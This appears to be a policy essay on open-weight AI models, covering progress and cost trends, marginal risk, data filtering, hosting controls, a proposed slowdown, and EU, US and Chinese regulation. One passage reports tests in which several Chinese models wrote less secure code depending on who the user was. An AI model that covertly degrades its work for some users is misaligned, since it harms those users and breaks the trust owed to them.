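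Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. The MIRI analysis includes distilled models but doesn't count the cost of training their teachers. This exaggerates how fast a developer could advance without a teacher. But it suits the question of how soon others can copy an existing capability, because they will often have a stronger model to learn from, and an open release gives everyone one. The method also follows the cheapest model at each score, so an error that makes one model's training look too cheap can distort the whole trend. Recent reasoning models also complicate the measurement, because they reach high scores partly by doing more computation when they answer.

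Researchers also disagree about how much the gain depends on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested old and new designs and found a total gain of only 7.9 times for models trained with about 10¹⁵ operations. Extrapolating to 10²³ operations gives a gain of more than 20,000 times. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that measured progress would have been much smaller if developers had not kept using more computation. Someone with a single graphics card may therefore benefit much less than the table suggests. But the extrapolation extends five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments and leaves out improvements in data.

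Anson Ho, who led the two studies above, reports published estimates of the yearly gain ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold in his Epoch AI essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His own guess for all stages of training is 10-fold, with an 80% range from 2 to 50, and he thinks better data may explain more of the gain than better algorithms. He concedes that his earlier work wrongly assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any one time. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that some developers needed up to 61 times as much computation as others to reach the same capability.

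Even if training becomes only three times as efficient each year, a model with the capability that a rule was meant to catch would need just a ninth of the rule's threshold after two years. If the higher estimates are right, the main difference is that governments would have two years rather than eight before small groups could train such a model.

### Marginal risk

How much the loss of control matters depends on what a model adds to the tools people already have. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, the harm they make possible beyond what closed models and older technology already allow. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, summarises their method in six steps:

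1. Specify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Estimate the risk that would exist without open models.
3. Examine the defences that would exist without them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Assess how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues assessed the marginal risk of open models in two cases. They judged it low for the automated discovery of software flaws, partly because defenders can use AI too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, and thought good defences were hard to find. They also reviewed earlier studies of misuse and found many too incomplete to show that open models added any risk.

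The conclusion about software flaws dates from early 2024. By 2026, Kimi K3 could complete a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, so repeating the same steps might now lead to a different conclusion.

Tse and colleagues object that a series of releases can increase the total risk substantially even if each looks acceptable. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 5% over the one before, the total rises by 63%. This is a good argument against comparing each new model only with the last open one, but it doesn't apply to the method as Kapoor and colleagues set it out, because their second step compares against a world with no open models.

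Critics also disagree about who should have to prove what. Özcan and colleagues argue that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake, because nobody can undo a release. Kapoor and colleagues say that an incomplete study may still reach the right conclusion but isn't enough to establish an added risk, though they don't treat weak evidence of harm as proof of safety. Their method doesn't settle what a developer should do while the evidence is incomplete, and they acknowledge that it can't weigh risks against benefits or account for the downsides of keeping a model closed.

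Developers can also argue that someone else will soon publish an equally capable model anyway. If a competitor would do so in four months, releasing now makes the capability available only four months sooner. But the release may help the competitor finish sooner, and if every developer accepts this argument, none will wait.

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested the model to estimate how capable a deliberately misused version could become in biology and hacking. It found that such a version would be less capable than its closed o3 model and would add little to what other open models could do. OpenAI was assessing its own product, although it published the results.

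### Filtering the training data

A safeguard must be part of the weights to last after release. Tse and colleagues consider removing hazardous material from the training data one of the most durable options, because a model can't be made to recall what it never learned. Methods for making a trained model forget such material tend to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

In 2025, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The models did no worse on unrelated tasks. The effect of this filtering withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about such threats, making it more than ten times as durable as earlier safeguards added after pretraining.

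Filtering has several limits. A model can still use hazardous information from a prompt or a search tool. Researchers also don't know exactly which training texts produce which abilities, so filtering seems better suited to specialised facts than to general skills. Hacking, for instance, depends heavily on programming ability, which developers want their models to have. Filtering also has to happen before pretraining, so a developer that discovers a problem in a finished model would have to pay for pretraining again. If enough further training can restore the missing knowledge, the protection weakens as training gets cheaper.

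### What defenders and safety researchers gain

A security team can run an open model on its own machines, adapt it to its own code, and keep details of unpatched flaws away from outside companies. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) argue that defenders can't safely let a few providers control their access to tools, what the tools cost, and whether they can inspect them. All three work wholly or partly for security firms, so they have a stake in the question.

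Pesoli and colleagues also explain why cheaper models may not help defenders much. They calculate the cost of each confirmed flaw as

(cost of generating reports + cost of checking them) ÷ number of real flaws

Suppose a model produces 1,000 reports of possible flaws for $2,000, experts spend half an hour checking each at $100 an hour, and 100 of the flaws are real. Each confirmed flaw then costs $520. A free model would reduce this only to $500, because nearly all the money goes on checking. Writing, reviewing and distributing the repairs adds to the cost.

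Attackers don't have to repair anything, but they need to do much more work to turn a report of a possible flaw into a working attack, so cheap reports don't make serious attacks equally cheap. In 2024, one buyer was offering $5 million to $7 million for working attacks on iPhones.

The most impressive defensive results so far came from a closed model. Mozilla reported that Claude Mythos Preview found 271 of the bugs fixed in Firefox 150, 180 of them serious. This supports using AI for defence but gives little evidence about whether defenders need open weights.

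Safety researchers have a stronger case for open weights, since much of their work requires access to a model's internal calculations. Pilz and colleagues propose giving vetted researchers access without publishing the weights. This would support some of that work, but the developer, or whoever does the vetting, would decide who can check the developer's claims. Many studies don't need the newest model, so a developer could publish an older one and keep its most capable model closed.

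### Time to prepare

Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible people. During this period, governments can learn from the leading developers what to expect and arrange defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. Software companies can use the strongest models to find and fix flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

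Open models trail the best closed ones by two to eight months. That lag is only a rough measure of this period, because the open release may lack the particular capability that worries people. Developers may also discover a capability well before they release the closed model, but this gives defenders extra time only if the developers tell them. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview before any open model could match it at hacking, and Mozilla used the time to repair Firefox. An organisation that takes a year to install updates would gain little from a six-month lead.

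A lead doesn't help equally in every field. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable biological model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a somewhat weaker model. They suggest that in such fields governments may have to prevent the capability from spreading.

Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 to allow some time for preparation. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners evaluated the model first, then Z.ai widened access through its own service and published the weights only after completing its safety tests. The company could have stopped at any point before publishing the weights.

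### Hosting companies as a point of control

Companies that host very large models keep some control over how they are used. Kimi K3 needs at least a dozen data-centre cards, so most people can use it only through a host. Hosts can check who their customers are, watch for abuse, and refuse service. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large cloud companies could do more of this, and note that Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

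Companies that host an open-weight model have much less control over its use than a closed developer has. Sixteen providers offered DeepSeek-V3 in 2025, so a customer refused by one could have tried another, perhaps in a different country. A well-funded group can rent or buy the hardware and run the model privately. Websites that distribute weights can remove files, but copies may remain elsewhere. Tse and colleagues also report that restrictions on an original model often disappear when people upload modified versions.

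Falling costs will weaken the hosts' position further. If a given sum buys 30% more computation each year, a server that can run K3 will take almost nine years to fall to a tenth of its price. But people may not need K3 to get its abilities. Models that run on a single gaming graphics card are probably eight months to a year behind the best closed models, and K3 was about three months behind, so a model that runs at home might match K3 within five to nine months. Hosts may therefore keep some control over K3 itself for years but lose control over most of its abilities within a year. Home models could take longer to match K3 at hacking and other skills that general benchmarks measure poorly.

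### Open weights and an agreed slowdown

Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown won support from other leading developers. Pilz and colleagues had argued in 2023 that a pause among leading developers would probably work only while few others could build similar models. During a long pause, the access effect would keep increasing the number of developers who could. People could also keep using and adapting the models already on their computers.

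The Capabilities Index gives a rough idea of how long closed developers could pause before open models caught up. In July 2026 K3 was 5.2 points behind the best closed model, and open models had gained nearly a point a month since R1. If closed developers had paused then and open models had kept improving at that rate, the gap would have closed in just over five months. It might have taken longer, because open developers would have had no new closed models to learn from. Once open models had caught up, the paused companies would have faced strong commercial pressure to resume.

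A longer slowdown would therefore have to include the open developers or restrict the chips they use. Barnett describes a plan in which governments ban training above a set amount of computation, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track the production of new chips. People could keep using existing models, which Barnett doesn't consider catastrophically dangerous, so the weights already in circulation would not defeat the plan.

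Barnett rates a future release of a catastrophically dangerous model as "almost impossible" to reverse. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but running it takes only a few, so to enforce a reversal governments would have to monitor far smaller groups of chips. This rating is Barnett's own judgement, and he defines a dangerous model very broadly, to include any that someone could modify to help develop a harmful one. Tse and colleagues, by contrast, found no substantial evidence that open release makes people more likely to lose control of AI, and left that risk out of their framework.

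A limit on training computation would probably slow the leaders more than the followers. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* attributes progress at the frontier mainly to a nearly 5,000-fold increase in training computation, while methods that all developers share contributed a 7.5-fold gain. Better methods mattered more for cheaper models below the frontier, and those models could keep improving under the limit. Barnett's plan would therefore also restrict research that makes training more efficient. DeepSeek and Moonshot would have to stop publishing many of their methods, even if they could still publish weights.

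## Which rules apply to released weights, and what do governments propose?

As of the end of 2026, the EU, the United States and China generally allow companies to publish their models' weights. The EU exempts many open models from some of its documentation duties, but not those trained with the most compute. The US has no federal law specifically on open weights, and China requires companies to register certain releases while it decides on export controls. Nearly all of these rules apply to the developer until release and do little to control copies afterwards.

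### The EU's exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act (2024) places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning the company that develops it and makes it available in the EU, wherever that company is based. Under Article 53 a provider must do four things:

- keep technical documentation for regulators
- give information to companies that build on the model
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
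- publish a summary of the training data

Providers are exempt from the first two duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and instructions for use. The summary of training data is probably the harder of the two remaining duties, since most open-weight developers disclose little about their data.

The European Commission interprets "free and open-source" strictly in its July 2025 guidelines, so not every open-weight model qualifies. The guidelines exclude models whose licence forbids commercial use or requires very large companies to ask for permission. This rules out Mistral's Large 2411 and the Llama models whose licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to apply to Meta.

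The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold as posing systemic risk. Providers of systemic-risk models must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

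By the estimates used earlier, Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to pretrain, well over the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, and DeepSeek-V3 took about a third of the threshold. It is less clear whether Kimi K3 exceeds it. With 104 billion active weights, the model would reach 10²⁵ operations after about 16 trillion tokens, roughly the number Moonshot used to pretrain the much smaller K2. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so some Chinese models are over the threshold.

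Guarding weights against theft makes little sense once anyone can download them. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply, therefore requires them to secure a model's weights only until they publish them. The code also lifts this duty for any model less capable than one whose weights are already public, so each strong open release reduces the security it requires of closed developers.

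### When does someone who modifies a model become its provider?

The guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

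Hardly any fine-tuning comes close to the one-third threshold. A third of V3's pretraining would be about 890,000 GPU-hours, or $1.8 million at DeepSeek's assumed rental price. The s1 project used about a hundred-thousandth of the compute that would have made Muennighoff and colleagues the provider of a modified Qwen. Even turning V3 into the reasoning model R1 took DeepSeek only about 5% as many GPU-hours as training V3. Another company that did the same with a downloaded copy would have produced one of the most capable models of early 2025 without taking on a provider's duties under this test.

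The one-third rule will probably miss more such cases as fine-tuning improves, because a given gain in ability will take less computation. The Commission calls the criterion indicative and can revise it. A lower fraction would cover more of the important modifications, but also many hobbyists and small firms that cannot run the required tests.

A company can also become a provider without training a model. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from its licence, and another company builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, the guidelines treat the second company as the model's provider.

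### Federal policy in the United States

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict open weights, because the evidence then available did not justify it. It recommended that officials monitor the risks and prepare to act if the evidence changed.

The Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export model weights only for closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, since controlling them would have achieved little. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

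President Trump's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, supported releasing weights but left the decision to developers. It proposed helping start-ups and academics get computing power and called for CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. The plan did not create legal duties for developers.

An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary programme in which companies submit their most advanced models for government review. On 4 August White House officials told American companies that the programme would not cover open-weight models from China, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg (*China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, The Straits Times). The programme's framework was unpublished at the time and might stay that way, so it is hard to tell how it treats American open-weight models.

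The exemption probably changes less than it appears to. A Chinese company could already decline to take part in a voluntary programme, and CAISI can test any open model once the weights are out, as it did with DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. But the government gives up the chance to learn about a dangerous ability before the model is released.

A government can still restrict access to a closed model after its release. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to restrict access to newer models, including Claude Fable 5.

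Three proposals in Congress would affect open models in different ways:

- The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, sponsored by Representative Gabe Evans, would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026). Congress advanced it on 1 September. Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an editorial in a Chinese state newspaper, calls this a double standard.
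- The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June, would make developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that it would also stop states from regulating how companies develop AI for three years.
- A House bill introduced in July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. Such a power could stop a company's own service, but not a copy of a model on a computer abroad.

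### State laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law on frontier models. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and has no exemption for open weights. Making a model available for others to copy or modify counts as deploying it, so the developer must publish a transparency report by the time of release. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same computing threshold.

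Neither law has much effect on open-weight models at present. Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, and no released Chinese model had crossed the threshold of 10²⁶ operations as of 20 October 2026, according to estimates cited by ChinaTalk. An American company could still publish a model above the threshold, but it would have to comply. SB 53 requires disclosure and planning, but not state approval for a release.

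### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Exporting a restricted technology requires a licence. The list already covered some algorithms, which China added in 2020 after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok.

The draft restricts the core technology of a large model, including its weights, source code and architecture, if the model meets any one of three tests, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary:

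1. It took at least 10²⁶ operations to train.
2. It has at least two trillion weights.
3. It ranks in the world's top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above the two-trillion-parameter threshold, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. This threshold covers mixture-of-experts models that the 10²⁶-operation threshold misses, because training them takes little computation for their size. K3 would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, ten times as many as K2 had.

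The third test is the vaguest. It can be based on performance, usage, safety or training efficiency, and the draft does not name a ranking body, so a model could qualify through one narrow leaderboard.

Separate entries cover models trained on sensitive Chinese data, AI tools for finding software flaws, and AI that writes malicious code. The last falls under an outright prohibition if it meets certain thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems.

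Despite this long list, the ministry says it wants to encourage open releases. The controls would not cover technology already public through open-source release or academic papers. A company that wants to open-source a restricted technology could get an automatic licence, which would allow the export once it is registered, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Shivam reports that Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute thought it unclear how this would work.

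Foreigners could still use a restricted model through an app or online service, because the weights would stay in China. Installing the model on servers abroad would count as an export, though a Chinese company using its own overseas cloud could qualify for an automatic licence. The controls on large models therefore protect the technology more than they limit foreigners' use of it.

The table compares the main thresholds.

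| Rule | Status at the end of 2026 | Threshold | Treatment of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | In force | 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Same duties as closed models |
| California's SB 53 | In force | 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Same duties as closed models |
| US AI Diffusion Rule | Rescinded, never enforced | 10²⁶ operations | Exempt |
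| China's draft controls on large models | Proposed | 10²⁶ operations, two trillion weights, or a top-ten ranking | Automatic licence possible, exempt once public |

### Registration and the weeks after the consultation

The Chinese announcement's registration rule took effect immediately and applies until the final list comes into force. Companies must register with the ministry before they transfer any listed technology abroad or license it to foreign users. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered, published models and licensed them abroad, according to a state-media account cited in ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, so releases of leading open models continued after the draft.

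The consultation closed on 15 November. In early December, the law firms Yulchon and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described the controls as proposals, in *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026) and *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), respectively.

Developers had already begun to change what they release. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent removed some hacking functions from its Hy4 model before publishing it in November, and that Moonshot took a similar approach with K3.1 Pro. Alibaba announced its newest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. The proposed ban on malicious-code technology gives companies a clear reason to weaken these abilities, as do recent attacks. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October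 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

Alibaba's decision is harder to attribute to the draft. It had already kept a top model closed in the spring, apparently for business reasons, according to *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* in Transpacifica, a newsletter by Graham Webster of Stanford. Webster had suggested watching for two signs of government pressure: companies that used to publish their best models keeping them closed, and open models released with built-in limits. Both had appeared by November, but companies can have commercial or safety reasons for either.

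### The 2026 dispute over Chinese models

After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the debate over open weights in Washington became a debate about China. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Nvidia's Blackwell chips and improperly distilling American models. The New York Times reported that the White House preferred banning particular Chinese models to banning all of them, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.

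The case for such bans rests on two dangers. The first is that a model harms its users. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* points out that Chinese developers are subject to Beijing's laws and content rules, and reports tests in which several of their models wrote less secure code depending on who the user was. A ban could protect American companies and agencies from this. The second danger is that someone uses a model to attack others. A US ban does little about that, because attackers abroad can keep their copies. In July, K3 was also well behind the best closed models at hacking.

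More than 200 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Meta, Amazon, Google and OpenAI, have signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July that asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The signatories argue that open weights lower prices, free customers from dependence on one supplier, and let defenders use models as capable as the attackers'. They admit that a developer can't control published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but say that closed models can also fail or leak, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

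They also compare open weights to open-source software, which many people can inspect and repair. The comparison is only partly convincing, because nobody can yet read a model's weights the way a programmer reads source code to correct a faulty line, and fixing one unwanted behaviour may alter others. Outsiders can still test an open model more thoroughly than a closed one, so the argument is stronger for finding problems than for fixing them.

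Most of the signatories stand to gain from open models, because they sell chips, rent out servers, or host and adapt models that others have trained. The Decoder adds that many of them want to curb the market power of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Anthropic did not sign. It opposes a blanket ban on open-weight models, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory government safety reviews of both open and closed models. The argument for reviewing both is that a dangerous ability is no safer in a model anyone can download, and is harder to contain. Anthropic sells access to closed models and faces price competition from Chinese ones, so it would benefit from a rule that delayed its competitors' releases. But its own models would have to pass the same reviews. Voluntary testing that leaves out Chinese open models also puts the burden mainly on American companies.

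OpenAI's position is less clear. It signed the letter, but the Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models. OpenAI has interests on both sides, since it publishes some weights but earns its money from closed models. The letter defends distillation as a common technique and asks for narrow legal remedies against its abuse, but companies that accuse Chinese developers of copying their models have more reason to want broad remedies.

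Officials disagreed about mandatory reviews too. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said a regulatory regime would hurt the industry and be out of date within 48 hours. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an independent regulator, modelled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers, in which companies would have a significant say. Such a regulator could update its tests faster than Congress can pass laws, but the companies it supervised would strongly influence how demanding those tests were.

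### Testing, staging and thresholds

A mandatory test before release can prevent a model's weights from being published if someone has the power to refuse permission. After publication, the results only help defenders prepare. As costs fall, more models need testing each year, and people find cheaper ways to elicit abilities that the testers missed. A national requirement also does not bind a foreign developer that publishes its weights elsewhere, although the government could still bar domestic companies from offering the model.

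Staged release lets a developer halt a release while access still runs through its own service, as Z.ai could have done with GLM-5.3. The Manhattan Institute proposes combining staged release with protection from antitrust law, so that American laboratories could cooperate against security threats. In return, they would publish capable models on a regular schedule once independent evaluators had cleared them. The schedule would let customers plan ahead, but it could also put pressure on the evaluators to finish on time. Cheaper training shortens the period in which staging is useful, because a delay achieves little once another developer has published an equally capable model.

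The thresholds that determine which models a rule covers become less accurate over time. A limit on training operations lets more capable models through each year as training becomes more efficient. A limit on the number of weights misses small models that catch up with large ones. China's proposed limit of two trillion weights is more than 60 times the size of the models that fit on a gaming graphics card, which are about a year or less behind the best closed models. A company could also design a model to stay just under the limit. But the limit will cover more of the largest models as they grow. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion weights, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

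China's top-ten test doesn't become outdated in the same way, because the ranking changes as better models appear. But a model that is dangerous today is just as dangerous after ten better ones have been developed, and by then this test would no longer restrict its export. A ranking suits a government that wants to protect its industry's lead. To prevent misuse, a rule would have to name the dangerous ability and test for it directly, as the Chinese draft tries to do for malicious code. Such a rule would stay relevant as training gets cheaper, though testers would have to examine many more models.

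### Hosts, export licences and public money

Governments can still regulate the companies that run models after the weights are public. A ban on specific models would work mainly through hosts and business customers, which have offices, contracts and assets to lose. These companies could comply quickly, but the many American companies that now use Chinese models would face higher bills. Officials would also have to decide how much fine-tuning turns a banned model into a different one. Cheaper hardware makes it easier for users to run models themselves instead of through a host, particularly if a smaller model can do their work.

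American regulators are already imposing duties on data centres, but to control access to chips, not the use of open models. Under rules published in November 2026, a supplier needs a licence to export advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if a data centre won't share information about its customers, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use. Hosts could be required to run similar checks on people who want to use a hacking model.

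The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of how fast chips do arithmetic. The Commerce Department rates an H100 at just under 16,000 units, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 cards. At DeepSeek's training speed, those cards could repeat V3's pretraining in about five months. If training became three times as efficient each year, then after two years the same cards could produce an equally capable model in about 16 days. Better training methods therefore let developers do more within the limit, but faster chips don't, because fewer of them are enough to reach it.

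An export licence is most useful before publication, while a single company holds the weights. China's proposed exemption for public technology is consistent with this. Falling training costs also let foreign companies develop the same capability themselves sooner, so a licence protects a lead for less time. A licence could still delay the transfer of unpublished methods, which may save a competitor more than finished weights would.

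Public money can influence which models people choose without removing any copies. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that the US should make safer open-weight models a national priority, because otherwise the world will rely on Chinese ones. The July letter calls for computing power for start-ups and researchers, shared data, and evaluation tools. Users who only want a cheap and capable model might well choose a safer one if it performed as well, but attackers would keep using whichever model served them best.

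Lower training costs make public model projects more affordable, but Chinese developers benefit from them too, so a public project would have to keep spending to stay competitive. Stronger public models would also give more capabilities to anyone who downloads them, which is one reason to test the models before release.

Money spent on repairing widely used software or screening orders for synthetic DNA helps defend against misuse of open models, however many copies exist, as well as stolen closed models and attackers who use no AI. Cheaper models only partly reduce the cost of this work, since people still have to check and install the repairs.
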